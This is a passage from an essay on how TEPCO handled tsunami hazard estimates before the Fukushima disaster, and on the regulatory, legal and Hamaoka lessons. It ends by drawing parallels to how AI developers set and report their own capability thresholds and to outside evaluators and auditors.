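The estimates of 5.7 and 6.1 metres used a method that the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published in 2002. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's review, *Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, the method assumed that no earthquake along the trench off Fukushima would cause a tsunami, because the historical record contained none. Also in 2002, the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion said that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could happen anywhere along the trench. In 2008 TEPCO calculated what such an earthquake would mean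 for the plant by using the source of the 1896 tsunami, which had devastated the coast further north, and assuming it lay off Fukushima instead.

Evidence of the Jōgan tsunami of 869 predates the study of its sand that geologists published in 2001. A Soviet catalogue had listed the event in 1974 and cited 19 earlier studies. TEPCO did its own search for the sand, found some in the north of Fukushima Prefecture but none in the south, and concluded that it needed more research. A seismologist later remarked that the plant's own site could have no record of great tsunami damage because it had been a high cliff.

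The spring 2008 results reached Ichiro Takekuro, an executive vice president, according to *TEPCO knew of tsunami danger in 2008* (2011). In June 2009 TEPCO asked the civil engineers' society to work out what kind of earthquake it should assume. That month Yukinobu Okamura, a government tsunami expert, demanded to know why an official safety panel had not considered Jōgan, Lincoln Daily News (2012) reports. TEPCO raised some pump motors after its 6.1-metre estimate, but the IAEA found that the company had added no protection in response to the much higher estimate. In November 2010 TEPCO told a symposium that it had confirmed the plant's safety, with a maximum water level of 5.7 metres.

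On 7 March 2011 TEPCO finally took its figures to the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA). Synolakis and Kânoğlu write that TEPCO reported the 6.1-metre estimate, while news reports from August 2011 say that it presented both 2008 calculations. The briefing paper contained three diagrams, one of them based on the civil engineers' method, so both accounts may be right. The meeting lasted 30 or 40 minutes. TEPCO promised a fuller assessment but said it would not be ready for seven months, according to Associated Press' *Japan planned review of tsunami risk, but too late* (2012).

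Four days later the tsunami flooded the site and knocked out 12 of the plant's 13 emergency generators. Three reactors melted down.

### Would a better hazard map have helped?

Stein, Geller and Liu (2012) blame the maps in *Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it*. The 2010 national map gave parts of the Tohoku coast less than a 0.1 percent chance of strong shaking in 30 years, or no more than once in 30,000 years. The shaking came within two years. Stein and his co-authors argue that the earthquake record is almost always too short to settle a map's main assumptions, so mapmakers rely on what they already believe. They want mapmakers to publish the uncertainties and test each map against a very simple alternative, such as one that gives a whole region the same hazard.

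This explains well why official seismologists had ruled out magnitude 9. But TEPCO's 2008 calculation assumed a much smaller earthquake and still put the water almost 6 metres above the ground the reactors stood on.

That result also gives some support to the test Stein and colleagues propose. Assuming the same earthquake can strike anywhere along a trench is close to assuming equal hazard everywhere (the comparison is the author's). At Fukushima, this crude assumption did far better than the civil engineers' detailed division of the sea floor.

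Wong blames the inputs to the hazard analysis, not the mathematics. The experts relied too heavily on the historical record and left out an interpretation that sand left by past tsunamis already supported. The SSHAC procedure would have included that interpretation.

The author's own rough calculation shows how much that could have mattered. Three tsunami earthquakes had struck the strip beside the trench in about 400 years. Each could break about 200 of its 800 kilometres, so any one stretch would break about once every 530 years on average. According to *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (Acton and Hibbs, 2012), good international practice is to protect nuclear plants against events as rare as once in 10,000 years. If every such earthquake off Fukushima would have flooded the plant, TEPCO could have met that standard while setting the forecast aside only if it gave the forecast less than about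 a 5 percent chance of being right (530/10,000 ≈ 0.05). The 15.7-metre figure was the highest of several variations, so perhaps only one such earthquake in five would have flooded the plant. The threshold would then rise to about 27 percent, which is still a modest requirement for an official forecast.

TEPCO had tried a probabilistic study. Omoto reports that in 2006 it put the chance of a 10-metre tsunami at 1 in 100,000 a year. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012) found that TEPCO used low probabilities to argue that it needed no new defences, but also argued that probabilistic methods were too uncertain to act on. A company that uses both arguments can dismiss any estimate. Wong's remedy would probably have produced a better hazard curve, but it is hard to believe that TEPCO would have taken it more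 seriously than its own estimate of 15.7 metres.

### What other plants did

Acton and Hibbs, and Synolakis and Kânoğlu, argue that engineers could have prevented the accident with methods they already had.

In December 1999 a storm flooded part of the Blayais nuclear plant in France. French regulators then made all 19 of the country's nuclear stations reassess their flood risks. Some had to raise dikes, and all had to waterproof the rooms that held emergency equipment. The work took seven years and cost €110 million, or about €6 million a station. Japanese safety experts knew about Blayais, but industry officials told Acton and Hibbs that nobody had rigorously re-examined Japan's plants.

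One Japanese company was making similar changes at its Tokai plant, about 100 kilometres south of Fukushima Daiichi. It had built a wall around the seawater pumps and was sealing the two pits that held them. The tsunami entered the pit where workers had not finished sealing the pipe openings, and the plant lost one emergency generator. The finished pit stayed dry, so the plant kept its other two generators.

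Onagawa is the most interesting comparison, because it was the nearest plant to the earthquake and met a tsunami about as high as Fukushima Daiichi did. In 1968 its planners concluded that the likely maximum tsunami height there was about 3 metres, close to TEPCO's figure. But they also considered the tsunamis of 869 and 1611, and although they didn't know how high either had been locally, they set the ground level at 14.8 metres. The earthquake lowered the site by a metre and the water reached about 13 metres, leaving the plant less than a metre above it.

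The comparison is slightly unfair to TEPCO, because the civil engineers' method gave a tsunami height of 5.7 metres at Fukushima and 13.6 metres at Onagawa, which is closer to the great earthquakes in the historical record. From 2002 onwards, both companies could say they were following the standard method. But the method can't explain the design chosen for Onagawa in 1968, which is good evidence that planners with a poor historical record don't have to settle for a low design.

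Synolakis and Kânoğlu think that generators only 6 metres above the plant's base would probably have survived, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. This may be too optimistic, because the tsunami also destroyed the seawater pumps, which cooled most of the generators and carried away the reactors' heat. But the one generator that survived was cooled by air, and it was enough to keep Units 5 and 6 safe. Those two reactors were already shut down for maintenance and produced much less heat, so one dry generator might not have saved the others, but it would at least have given their operators light, instruments and more time.

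According to Nuclear Engineering International's *TEPCO rebuts media reports about 2008 tsunami predictions*, TEPCO says in its defence that the 2008 calculation was a voluntary exercise that assumed severe conditions without a reasonable model of the earthquake. TEPCO also points out that the real earthquake was much larger than the one in either calculation. These arguments could justify more study before building an enormous seawall, but they are a poor reason for leaving basement generator rooms unsealed in the meantime.

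### A regulator that asked for excuses

The Diet's commission interviewed 1,167 people and called the accident "manmade". It blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO.

NISA belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. From 2006, both NISA and TEPCO knew that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity. NISA had told plant operators that they didn't need to consider a long blackout, then asked them to write the justification. It kept no records of its instructions to reconsider the tsunami defences, so outsiders could not find out what it knew. TEPCO decided on its own to move the deadline for rechecking its earthquake safety from June 2009 to January 2016. The commission thought that TEPCO resisted new rules because they might force it to stop its reactors or weaken its position in lawsuits.

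The commission also found that electricity companies had been improperly involved in the civil engineers' choice of method, and that NISA had adopted the result without checking that it was valid. This makes it harder to separate a failure of method from a failure of use, because the companies had influenced a method that produced a low estimate and would have had to pay more if the estimate had been higher.

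The commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, went further and called the disaster "Made in Japan", blaming it on obedience and a reluctance to question authority. But the Onagawa plant, which survived the same tsunami, is also Japanese, so national culture can't be the whole explanation. Weak supervision is a better explanation, because it left each plant's safety dependent on its owner's habits.

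On balance, Fukushima was mostly a failure of use. TEPCO's own calculation was close to the truth, and the company had time to take at least some precautions. But the official method also contributed, because it gave TEPCO a respectable reason to call its result hypothetical.

### What the courts decided

Japanese courts have disagreed about whether anybody should have foreseen the tsunami.

In June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled, by three votes to one, that the state did not owe damages to people who had fled. The majority reasoned that if the government had ordered TEPCO to act on the 2002 forecast, TEPCO would have built a seawall designed for the tsunami it calculated. The real tsunami was larger and came from a different direction, so it would have flooded the plant anyway. The dissenting judge thought that the government should also have required watertight buildings.

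A month later the Tokyo District Court came close to the dissenter's view. In a shareholder lawsuit, it found the forecast reliable enough to require action and held that waterproofing could have prevented the disaster. It ordered four former executives to pay the company about 13.3 trillion yen, or nearly $100 billion. The Tokyo High Court overturned the order in June 2025 because it did not think the executives could have foreseen the tsunami.

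The courts ruled for the executives at every stage of the criminal case. In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of Takekuro and another former vice president, Sakae Muto. It did not accept that the forecast had shown them a realistic possibility of a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level of 10 metres.

These rulings don't settle whether TEPCO made a good engineering decision. A criminal court has to be sure before it sends someone to prison, and the prosecution's case was largely about whether the executives had a duty to stop the reactors. An engineer deciding whether to seal a door needs much less evidence. If companies use legal foreseeability as their safety standard, they will protect against a danger only after it is nearly certain, which defeats the purpose of worst-case planning.

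### Hamaoka

In 2012 Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, a more independent regulator with stricter rules. The Hamaoka plant, on the coast south-west of Tokyo, shows how a company could still get round a good method.

Acton and Hibbs had praised Hamaoka's owner, Chubu Electric, for strengthening the plant against earthquakes more than the rules required. In January 2026 Chubu Electric announced that it might have chosen its design ground motions improperly. It had told the regulator that it simulated 20 versions of an earthquake's shaking and used the one closest to the average. But it had sometimes produced many sets of 20 and picked among them, and in other cases had chosen the version it wanted, then generated 19 others that made this one look average.

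Suppose, for illustration, that the representative motion varies from set to set with a standard deviation of 10 percent. Someone who produces ten sets and keeps the weakest will get a design motion about 15 percent too low on average, even though each set follows the approved procedure. A reviewer who sees only the final set will find nothing wrong with it.

The regulator learned about the problem from a whistleblower and then halted its review of the plant. A stricter method and a stronger regulator had not revealed the problem, because the company controlled which calculations the regulator saw.

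### Who may raise the worst case for an AI model

TEPCO decided whether to raise its own design tsunami, and raising it would have meant paying for new defences and perhaps losing months of electricity sales. When the plant failed, about 150,000 people had to leave their homes. AI companies are in a similar position (this comparison and the others in the rest of this section are the author's). A company sets its own capability thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. If it has, the company must pay for safeguards or delay a product, while most of the people a catastrophe would harm have no part in the decision.

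Outside evaluators can help, but they depend on the companies for access. In 2025 METR relied partly on assurances from OpenAI that it could not verify. Companies that joined its pilot programme in 2026 could leave without public notice, so a reader who saw no report on a company couldn't tell whether it had left to avoid a bad one. Anthropic's redactions to METR's November study raise a similar problem. Some secrecy is reasonable, since competitors and attackers would also read the study, but readers can't tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or a weak argument.

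Companies can also change what a high result obliges them to do. Anthropic did so in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy narrowed its promise to pause. It argued that if it stopped alone, less careful competitors would set the pace. It also said that test results were often ambiguous and that one company could not meet the strongest security standards without government help. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, worried that without clear thresholds the danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm.

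Anthropic's argument about competitors has no good parallel at Fukushima. If TEPCO had closed the plant, no rival would have rushed to build a less safe one. Anthropic also published the change and its reasons, while TEPCO privately postponed its safety recheck by more than six years. Still, a promise gives the public little protection if the company can rewrite it when it becomes hard to keep, however good its reasons.

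Outside auditors may be the next step. The White House said on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire them by 31 December. The commitment is voluntary, and the minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until the end of January, so the auditors may have to start without them. An auditor also has a reason to soften its criticism if the client can replace it. NISA had a related weakness, because its technical support agency employed experts on loan from the nuclear industry who might not want to criticise their employers. The value of the audits will depend largely on whether the auditors can see unredacted evidence and say publicly when a company refuses to show it.

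### How far the parallel holds

NISA had legal authority over TEPCO but barely used it, so legal powers alone would not be enough for AI evaluators. They would also need their own experts and the right to see a company's unfavourable calculations, including those it decided not to use.

The AI evaluators of 2026 are more open than NISA was, although they have no power to stop a release. METR publishes its reasoning and says when a company has withheld something. When METR doubted that Anthropic was still below its research threshold, outsiders at least knew there was a dispute. Hardly anyone outside TEPCO could have disputed its 15.7-metre tsunami estimate before March 2011, because TEPCO had not published it.

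Anthropic's later announcement that it had met the threshold shows that a company will sometimes raise its worst case against its own interests. However, Anthropic made the announcement in the prospectus for a share sale, and investors can sue a company that leaves a known risk out of a prospectus. TEPCO, by contrast, feared that admitting a risk would help the people suing it. If these legal incentives influenced the two companies, lawmakers could strengthen the incentive to disclose by penalising developers that hide worrying internal results and protecting those that report them early.

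Regulators could also require inexpensive precautions while experts study an uncertain estimate. TEPCO sent its calculation out for study and did not move its generators in the meantime. Under a better rule, a company whose own estimate exceeded its design basis would have to tell the regulator within weeks and take modest steps, such as sealing doors or moving a generator uphill. An AI developer with a worrying but uncertain test result could restrict access to the model and monitor its use more closely until it had run better tests. A false alarm would cost the developer a few weeks of sales.
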